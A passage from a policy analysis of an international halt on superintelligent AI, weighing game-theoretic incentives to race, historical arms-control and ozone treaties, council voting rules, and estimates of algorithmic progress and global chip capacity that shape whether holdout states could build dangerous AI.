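A critic writing on the forum LessWrong in 2026 went further and called a pause a dominated strategy, meaning that a state does better by building AI no matter what the others do. The critic argues that cooperation in a repeated game requires the game to continue, and whoever first reached a self-reinforcing lead in AI would end it. The critic also argues that states could not verify that their rivals had stopped, because secret work on ASI can look just like safe research until very late.

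The critic uses a rule called minimax regret to decide what a state should do under that uncertainty. For each choice, the state works out how much it could regret not having chosen differently, then picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. In the critic's model, a state that paused while a rival won control of the world would regret it much more than a state that built when it should have paused. Every state reasons this way, so they all build.

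The main reply is Scher's point that a misaligned ASI would kill its owner too. The critic's model explicitly assumes that winning is worth having. Once disaster is possible, a pause is no longer strictly dominated, because a state that holds back does better in at least one case. The critic responds that the danger makes a pause even harder to keep, since the most reckless states would be the most willing to break it. That is a serious point, but in making it the critic concedes that some states would have good reason to hold back.

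Whether a state builds ASI depends partly on how likely it thinks disaster is. Let V be the value of building ASI successfully, R the value of restraint, and L the loss if it goes wrong. If the state thinks disaster has probability q, building is worth (1 − q)V − qL on average. It builds if this is more than R, which is the case when q is below (V − R)/(V + L). With V = 10, R = 6 and L = 100, the threshold is 4/110, or about 3.6 percent. A government that put the danger at 5 percent would hold back, and one that put it at 2 percent would build.

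For comparison, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert forecasts of human extinction from AI are often about 5 percent. It also cites data on more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. A leader who accepted such figures would hold back, but only narrowly. If L were 50, the threshold would rise to 6.7 percent, and a leader who believed the 5 percent figure would build.

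The threshold of 3.6 percent also holds only if nobody else will build ASI when this state doesn't. If the state thinks a rival has an even chance of building it, the danger is the same whoever builds it, and coming second is worth nothing, the threshold rises to about 12 percent. If a rival were certain to build, building would be the better choice for the state at any risk short of certain disaster. A government could therefore believe every warning about ASI and still race if it no longer expected the halt to hold.

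Roussel and colleagues find much the same in a model of two states that can race or pause. When both think losing control would be extremely harmful, each pauses whatever the other does. When they think it would be somewhat less harmful, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In a third case, which they call Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard thinks the danger is small enough to risk and races to overtake it. This case probably best describes a holdout facing a coalition. They think a stable pause is becoming more likely because fear of ASI is growing, and cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is shown to be safe. But those polls are weak evidence about governments that might stay outside a halt.

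The reply to the critic therefore works only if outsiders believe that ASI would probably kill them and that others will hold back. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some nations might not understand the danger and might be reckless enough to go ahead, which is why they want monitoring and enforcement. If there are several capable outsiders, the least worried government could end the halt alone, even if most of the others are afraid.

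### Japan and the naval treaties

The best historical case for the pessimists is Japan's departure from the naval treaties between the world wars. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It fixed the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American figure and accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

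For some years the treaty worked as intended. The signatories scrapped ships and stopped laying down new battleships, but competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Japan got better terms this time, with about 70 percent of the American tonnage across these classes and equality in submarines, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which its naval staff cared about most. Many Japanese officers were furious, and later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the deal.

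After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, its army and navy gained increasing control over its policy. In 1934 Japan demanded the same overall naval limit as the United States and Britain, and they refused. That December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun work on the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever built. The limits on battleships lasted less than fifteen years, about half as long as the halt some advocates want.

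Japan had not risen far enough for this to be a clear case of a rising state rejecting terms it had accepted when it was weak. By the usual estimates of historical output, its economy was only about a fifth the size of America's in the mid-1930s. It had gained some ground because the Depression hit the United States harder, and because it had built its navy close to the treaty limits while the Americans had not. But it was still far from the equality at which power transition theory predicts the greatest danger. In March 1934 Congress had authorized the US Navy to build up to its own limits, so Japan could expect its relative position at sea to get worse.

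Dissatisfaction explains more. Japanese officers resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority and thought it left their country unable to defend itself. They had also gained enough power at home to act on that view. A few admirals, including Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that the limits restrained the United States more than Japan, because America could easily win an unrestricted building race. They were right, and American shipyards outbuilt Japan's many times over during the Second World War.

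## The view that lasting restraint depends on fair terms for weaker and rising states

The Japanese officers who resented the naval treaties objected to their country's rank as well as to the number of ships it could build. People who hope fair terms could sustain an AI halt take such grievances seriously.

The repeated game shows why better terms might help. In the earlier example, the weight a state had to place on the future to keep complying rose from 0.5 to 0.8 because a weaker coalition could do less to punish it for breaking out. If better terms made restraint worth 7.5 to the state instead of 6, the required weight would fall back to (10 − 7.5)/(10 − 5), or 0.5. Founders who were losing the power to threaten a rising state could therefore offer it more to stay, as long as it believed the offer would keep pace with its growth.

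### India's case against the nuclear treaty

The best-known complaint about unequal terms came from India, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests to an American audience in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). The essay argues that the NPT arbitrarily divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots.

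The treaty draws that line by date. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off, so it counts as a nuclear-weapon state. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, a group Singh calls a closed club.

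In theory the nuclear-weapon states were working toward disarmament, which would have ended the division. Singh thinks the treaty's members gave up on disarmament in 1995, when they extended the NPT's original 25-year term indefinitely and without conditions. In Singh's view, this made the five arsenals legitimate forever. Singh argues that India could have kept the option of building weapons, without openly arming itself, if the members had not formally accepted those arsenals.

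Singh also asks why nuclear deterrence should be good for the West and bad for India. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed ally protects them both. India's complaint was partly about safety, because it had sought similar guarantees in the 1960s, after a border war with China and China's first nuclear test, and didn't get them.

India's record gives the argument some support. India called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1965. It was also an original party to the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, which apply the same rules to every member. Under the chemical weapons convention, it declared a stockpile in 1997 and had destroyed it by 2009.

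Fairness may still not have been the main reason for India's nuclear tests. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian wrote that the talk of nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the tests, and that India was already more secure than ten years before. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, along with a strong public desire for international recognition. If India wanted recognition, its rank did matter. But a fairer treaty that left China's arsenal in place would not have solved India's security problem.

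### What a halt would leave the leaders

An AI halt would avoid the worst inequality of the NPT because it would bind its founders too. MIRI also intends the halt to end once people have solved the problems that ASI poses.

The leaders would nonetheless keep most of the world's AI chips, the strongest existing models and the votes on the council. The draft also has a cut-off date, because states could keep the large models they had trained before the halt but could not train new ones. A state that became able to train such models in year fifteen could not lawfully do so, although American companies had done it before the halt, and it might feel much as India did about China's 1964 nuclear test.

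Such a state could use other countries' models. Many are free to download, but the strongest usually are not, and a government can cut off access to them. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. During a halt, a country that lost access could not train a replacement of the same size.

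The promise to end the halt also resembles the promise to disarm. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years, but they set no deadline. Under their voting rules, the United States and China would presumably both have to agree that the conditions had been met. A rising state might suspect the two countries of waiting until the moment suited them and then building the first ASI themselves. Another suggested condition, a development project under global monitoring, could reassure rising states if they helped run it.

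The comparison with India fails in one important respect, because India could reasonably believe that a bomb would make it safer, while a government that accepted the warnings about misaligned ASI could not believe the same of ASI. Such a government would lose little by going without it. Its complaints would be about chips, access to existing models and a say in the rules, all of which the founders could share without letting anyone build ASI. They might hesitate to share chips, since a state could later use them to break out of the halt.

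### Who would sit on the council

MIRI's report and the earlier draft on the book's website give weaker states very different amounts of power. The report's Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. It could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, though Scher and colleagues leave the choice to negotiation. Until then, the council could invite other states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, so states without a vote would at least not have to fund it.

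A small council can decide more easily. Suppose each member would support a useful proposal nine times out of ten, independently of the others. If all must agree, a council of two would adopt the proposal 81 percent of the time, a council of five 59 percent, and a council of fifteen only 21 percent. This matters for safety because an emergency change to the training threshold would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

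The same rule would make it hard for a rising state to get in. The United States and China would both have to agree to admit it, so China could keep out India or Japan, and the United States could keep out Russia. A country could therefore build one of the world's largest chip industries and still have no vote.

The earlier draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats by right, and all the treaty's members elect the other ten by region for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote, most decisions need only a majority, and nobody has a veto. The ten elected members could therefore outvote all five permanent ones and, for example, order an inspection in the United States against its wishes. Weaker states would like this, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting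 it.

Rising states might not like it for long either, because it reserves seats for the same five countries that Singh complained about. Britain and France would have permanent seats because they were on the winning side in 1945. India, Germany and Japan would have to win elections, as would South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential parts and machines for the AI chip industry. The main text of the treaty sets the number of reserved seats, and any single member could block an amendment to that text. Rising states could ask for a better place at the review conference every three years, but they would have little reason to expect one.

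The IAEA's rule for choosing its Board of Governors could adapt better to changes in power. The board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and adds the most advanced state from any region that those ten don't cover. All the agency's members elect the other 22, also taking region into account. Every state on the board has one vote, and a majority decides most questions. The rule doesn't name the advanced states, so a country that develops its nuclear industry can take a seat without a change to the statute.

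Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, follows the arguments over this board from the beginning. In 1956, while twelve governments were drafting the statute, India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the agency and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The next year India had a seat, as the most advanced state in South Asia. The seat did not depend on joining the NPT, which didn't yet exist. In 1984 the members also agreed to add a designated seat for China, although the change did not come into force until 1990.

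The board's membership has changed less than its rule allows. Its members choose their own successors, and during negotiations that began in 1969 the United States acknowledged that eleven of them were effectively permanent. In the 1990s a group of experts found fair support for a list of criteria for "most advanced", but could not agree on how much weight to give each. In 1999 the agency voted to enlarge the board to 43 seats. The change needs acceptance from two-thirds of the agency's members, and by 2025 only 68 of the necessary 120 had accepted it. Eight of those acceptances came in the previous eight years, and at that pace the rest would take another half-century.

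This suggests that a halt's founding treaty has to include a rule for reassigning council seats, because states may never ratify one added later. Scher and colleagues say they modeled their council on the IAEA board, but they left out this rule. They could not simply copy it, because a seat for the states most advanced in AI would reward countries for approaching what the halt forbids. Allocating seats by each state's share of the chips under inspection might be safer, though it would still give governments a reason to build more data centers.

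### A coalition that middle powers start

In late 2025 a group of researchers proposed that middle powers start the coalition themselves, with the United States and China as the possible holdouts. They argue that middle powers can't win a race to ASI and can't stop one by acting alone. Siding with a superpower in the hope that it respects their independence after it wins would not protect them from an ASI that nobody could control.

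The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. The researchers wanted a coalition large enough to pressure a superpower but possible to assemble without one. Governments could sign early without much risk, since they would not have to impose sanctions until enough others had signed.

The population requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The European Union, Britain and Japan together produce more than a fifth of world output at market exchange rates, but they have only about 8 percent of the world's people. India has almost 18 percent, so adding India would be enough. Without India, they would need something like Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Mexico. Rich middle powers could not put the agreement into effect alone, and the poorer countries they needed would be well placed to ask for better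 terms.

Members would accept inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outside states and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outside state moved on to more dangerous research, members would impose heavier penalties, from targeted sanctions to a full economic embargo. The agreement would set out these steps in advance, and all members would take them together, so that a superpower could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defense, arguing that the research was as threatening as an armed attack.

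The researchers hope that countries would lose more by staying outside the coalition as it grew. Eventually either superpower could badly damage the other's AI program by joining, and both might then prefer a halt to a race. The researchers admit that this depends on timing, because a government that thought it was about to build ASI might accept almost any embargo for the chance of winning.

The most obvious weakness, which a critic raised online, is that the United States could press the members one at a time. Sharing the burden of retaliation doesn't help much if each government can be offered a separate reward for leaving early. One of the researchers agreed that the first version of the plan had not dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the same reply, the researcher put more trust in conviction, arguing that a government would be much harder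 to tempt away if its leaders thought the United States would end up dismantling their state even if ASI went well than if it had joined for shallow reasons.

Penalties for defecting would work best on countries that trade more with the coalition than with the United States. They would do little to keep Canada or Mexico in the coalition, since both sell most of their exports to the United States. They might also deter some governments from joining.

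Both superpowers are already recruiting middle powers. About two dozen countries, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Daily News. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese coalition.

Forethought, a research group, has published advice to middle powers that would split such a coalition. It suggests that they support the United States in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, and be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if the Americans refuse. It also advises them to demand a pause if the United States seems headed for total dominance, but the United States might well refuse, since it would give up a great deal by pausing if the danger from misalignment was low. Governments that followed this advice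 would use their best leverage to get AI rather than to stop it. But if the superpowers wanted a halt, the chip-making countries could use the same leverage to get a vote.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* gives middle powers a smaller role. It argues that they cannot enforce a pause but can draft and promote rules that rivals have their own reasons to want, such as human control over lethal force. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have gone further by calling for binding limits. But they do not speak for their governments, and Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to begin with its own ban.

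### How China and India came to join the ozone treaty

The strongest evidence for this view is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had produced and used most of them. China and India used few but expected to make a great many refrigerators, and both refused to sign.

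Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped importing goods that contained CFCs. The protocol also made membership easier for poorer countries. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts for ten years.

That was not enough for China and India, which wanted help to pay for the substitutes. In London in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. The London meeting also changed the voting rules, so that a vote to tighten the limits needed a majority of the developing countries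 and a majority of the other members.

It is difficult to say how much the fund and the trade ban each contributed to this, because they arrived almost together. But the trade ban was already in the treaty when China and India refused to sign, and they joined only after the fund existed. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, which has been in force for longer than a thirty-year halt would last. The members have also adjusted its terms as countries changed. In 2016 they agreed to reduce a group of gases that had replaced CFCs, and China, by then much richer than India, committed to freezing its use of them four years before India.

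A halt could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund and voting rules, but not its ten-year delay for poor countries. A few more years of CFCs from those countries did limited harm, whereas letting one state train large models might end the halt. The payments would also have to be far larger. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a modest cost, and the fund's $240 million over three years came to $80 million a year. If a halt cost a country with a $4 trillion economy, about the size of India's, 1 percent of its output, it would lose $40 billion a year, 500 times as much.

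### A test ban that 44 states can block

Giving every important state a say can also go wrong. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions by anyone, so on paper it is fairer than the NPT. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time.

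Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

India disliked the rule too. Singh says the negotiators added it at the last minute, at China's insistence, to force India to sign, and that it broke the principle that no treaty can bind a state without its consent. That legal objection is weak, because India remained free to stay out and the rule only made everyone else wait. His stronger objection is that an equal ban on testing preserved the advantage of the five nuclear-weapon states, which had carried out more than 2,000 tests before they offered to stop. A rising state could make the same objection to a limit on AI training that began after the leaders had trained their best models.

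The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has done some good without being in force. Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon. But the treaty's inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until all 44 required states have ratified it. An AI halt would need inspectors within months, so it could not wait for every important state to ratify. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The middle-power plan's 20 percent rule likewise names no country, so no single government could hold it up.

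### Why five states joined the NPT late

Five important states that had rejected the NPT joined it in the 1990s, under the same terms as before. If fair terms were essential, these states should have stayed out until the terms improved.

France and China gave up little by joining the treaty, because both had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and so could keep them. France had promised in 1968 to act as if it were a member. It joined in 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program and made the spread of nuclear weapons a more urgent concern. China had long condemned the treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. But by 1991 it wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and once France had announced that it would join, China was the only one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognized that had not agreed to do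 so. It joined a few months before France.

South Africa had more to give up, since it had secretly built six nuclear bombs. It dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the government felt less threatened, and it wanted to end the country's isolation as apartheid ended. Some historians suspect it also didn't want to leave the bombs to a Black-led government.

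Argentina and Brazil had called the NPT discriminatory for decades, and both had learned to enrich uranium outside it. After military rule ended in the 1980s, they began to open their nuclear sites to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect them. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995, when its government wanted closer relations with the United States and easier access to foreign technology. Brazil, by then one of very few countries still outside the treaty, followed in 1998 for similar reasons. Its congress tied its approval to the promise of disarmament, which shows that Brazil still considered the treaty unfair.

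These cases suggest that security, a change of government and the harm from isolation can matter more than fair terms. Argentina and Brazil partly support the view that fair terms matter, since they agreed to inspect each other on equal terms before they accepted the NPT. But a halt might not be able to wait for a country's circumstances to change. South Africa joined the NPT 23 years after it opened for signature, and had built all six of its bombs before joining. China and France joined after 24 years, Argentina after nearly 27 and Brazil after 30.

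## How many states could build dangerous AI after thirty years

A coalition can wait for holdouts to change their minds only while those states are unable to build dangerous AI. Supporters of chip controls think very few outside states could build it within thirty years. Pessimists expect the number to grow as wealth and skill spread, and each additional state raises the chance that one of them ends the halt. The number depends largely on how many chips a dangerous model would need by then.

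### How the need for chips would shrink

Suppose training a dangerous model takes C FLOP when the halt begins, and better methods divide this requirement by g every year. After t years, training takes C/g^t FLOP. If each dollar also buys h times as much computing as it did the year before, the cost of training is divided by (g × h)^t over the same period.

One H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed, which is typical of real training, does about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. A cluster of sixteen, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need five years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, for example, which is about what the long-run trend predicts for the largest runs of 2026, would take 80,000 H100s one year. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $2.5 billion.

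| Yearly gain from better methods | Chip-years needed after thirty years | Years until 1,000 H100s could do the run in a year | Years until the run fits under the 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4,600 | 46 | 72 |
| 20 percent | 340 | 24 | 38 |
| 30 percent | 31 | 17 | 26 |
| Threefold | 0.0000000004 | 4 | 6 |

The column for 1,000 chips matters because MIRI is unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site that small. At 20 percent a year, such a hidden site would become dangerous after 24 years.

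A threefold gain every year for thirty years multiplies to a factor of 2 × 10^14, which would let a single H100 finish the run in about a hundredth of a second. That can't be right, since there must be some minimum amount of computing below which no training method works, but the calculation shows how much depends on whether the research bans hold outside the coalition. If they don't hold, the initial estimate of the computing needed matters less. If a dangerous model needed 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times more than in the example, the coalition would gain 25 years with annual gains of 20 percent but only four years with threefold annual gains.

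Cheaper hardware would add to the problem. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the training compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that pace, the cost of a given amount of compute would fall by a factor of about 2,600 over thirty years. A halt would restrict chip research, so a slower pace seems more likely. If chips improved by 5 percent a year and methods by 20 percent, the cost of the chips needed would fall from $2.5 billion to about $2.4 million after thirty years.

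### How fast methods have improved

Published estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from 3 to 60 times, according to Barnett. Anson Ho compared many of them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to AI systems from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. On updated data, the uncertainty ranged from 1.5 to 64 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times, partly by comparing smaller and larger models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two similar figures. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed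 in 2025 that the figure was about 4 times, and a study of the falling price of using open models found about 3 times after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

Studies of newer models give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses mainly a statistical method, which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about 6-fold a year. The researchers also directly compared models with earlier ones they matched using less compute. The median reduction was about 10-fold a year, but single cases ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the researchers consider this second method quite unreliable.

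Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the highest figure for how fast the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by ability, drew a line at each level through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median was 16 times a year. An average across levels, weighted by Scher's judgment, was 60 times a year, which would halve the compute needed every two months. Scher forecast a lower rate of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

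Trend lines fitted to so few models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain in compute efficiency repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or more than 200 million times. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

Scher's analysis measures how fast developers catch up with an existing ability. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a follower can train its model on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 percent of the compute. If the halt worked, there would be no ASI to distill. An outside state would have to get past the existing frontier by itself, so the highest catch-up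 rates are probably a poor guide to how fast it could do so.

### Whether research slows without compute

The table's gains of 10 to 30 percent a year are far below any of these estimates. The main reason to expect such a drop is that past gains may have depended on growing compute. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a halt would end that growth.

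*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger. In the researchers' experiments, a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Efficiency could therefore seem to improve every year just because companies were training larger models.

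This evidence has a large gap because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. An outside state could work on improving its data without many chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives compute an even larger role. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Taken literally, this means progress would stop wherever compute stopped growing, which is hard to believe of a country with good researchers and thirty years to work.

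Barnett's 2025 paper is more worrying for a halt. Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these improvements, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters of sixteen H100s unmonitored. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now do in a little over a day. Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow research dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal limits on the research itself.

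Newer improvements took more computing to develop, however. Excluding those that took almost none, the FLOP used to develop each improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, a typical one would take 10^24 FLOP, the halt's normal ceiling, and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett's list leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the total computing used was higher than these figures. But researchers with few chips would probably learn to waste less computing.

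These findings are compatible if a method takes little compute to invent but a lot to test at full size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that needs half as much compute as its rival at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandth as much at 10^25. A state with small clusters might discard that method, and might also waste years on methods that work only in small models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

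A gain of 10 to 30 percent a year therefore seems plausible for a state with few chips and few experienced researchers. This is a guess, because nobody has seen AI research under a halt. A state with a large stock of chips and a national program might do much better.

### What an outside state would start with

An outside state could start with "open-weight" models that developers in other countries have already released. The numbers these models learned in training are public, so anyone can run the models or train them further. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking Chinese releases. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expected companies to keep releasing highly capable models if governments mostly left them alone.

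Nobody can withdraw these models from circulation. The weights of the top ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett points out that there is no way to prove someone has deleted every copy.

The state could save a great deal of compute by training a released model further. If the model had already received nine-tenths of the training that a dangerous one needs, which is a generous assumption, the remaining tenth would take 8,000 chip-years. Research that improved training efficiency by 20 percent a year would take about thirteen years to save as much compute, and at 10 percent a year it would take about 24. The coalition's lower limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, would not bind a state outside the coalition.

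Released models could also help with the research. The best evidence on how much AI helps is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the tests. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

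If AI doubled the pace of an outside state's research, an annual gain of 10 percent would become 21 percent. After thirty years, a dangerous model would need about 260 chip-years instead of 4,600. An outside state might not get that much help at first, since Anthropic has stronger models than anyone can download and far more compute for experiments. But AI would partly replace skilled researchers, which would weaken the do-not-assist rules.

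METR's finding also raises doubts about the assumption that no existing model is yet catastrophically dangerous, which is why Barnett's plan would let states keep running existing models. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous one, and the strongest models may be getting close to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. If a company released such a model before the halt, the coalition would have to watch very small clusters everywhere, because by Barnett's estimate a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

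### Who has the chips now

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country with half a percent of that capacity could complete the 10^27 FLOP run in a year.

Most of this capacity is American. Five US companies owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by the electricity its chips use. It forecasts that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent, Europe about 5 percent, and all other countries outside the United States about 11 percent. Training is even more concentrated. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models.

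The gap between the two leaders is large when single sites are compared. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, though the true number could be between 36,000 and 141,000. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, and the chips inside from Huawei's sales. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger would need about a year for the 10^27 FLOP run, and Colossus 2 less than four weeks.

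Chinese companies make up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China would lose most of that capacity if it were outside a halt and the coalition banned rentals. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, so it would still have plenty of room for its own chips.

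Smaller sites would be harder to spot by satellite. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a government could spread a large training run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Barnett adds that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand. Meters built into the chips could help, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Chips that countries buy before then would have no meters.

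The Gulf states have the money to buy large stocks of AI chips early. The United Arab Emirates is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners that would eventually draw five gigawatts. In November 2025 the US government allowed one Emirati and one Saudi company each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Cottier and Bye rate chips of that generation at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each company could have the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s, enough to complete the 10^27 FLOP run in a year.

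India was further behind. By late 2025 its government had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips of various types for researchers and companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have since announced much larger investments there. Foreign companies will own many of the chips in India and the Gulf, but a government that left the halt could seize any on its territory.

Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of planned multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States, Europe and China, more than it expects all of Europe to have by 2031. Developers may never finish some of these projects. The chips in them would also wear out, so in the later years it would matter more who could make new ones.

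### Who could make chips later

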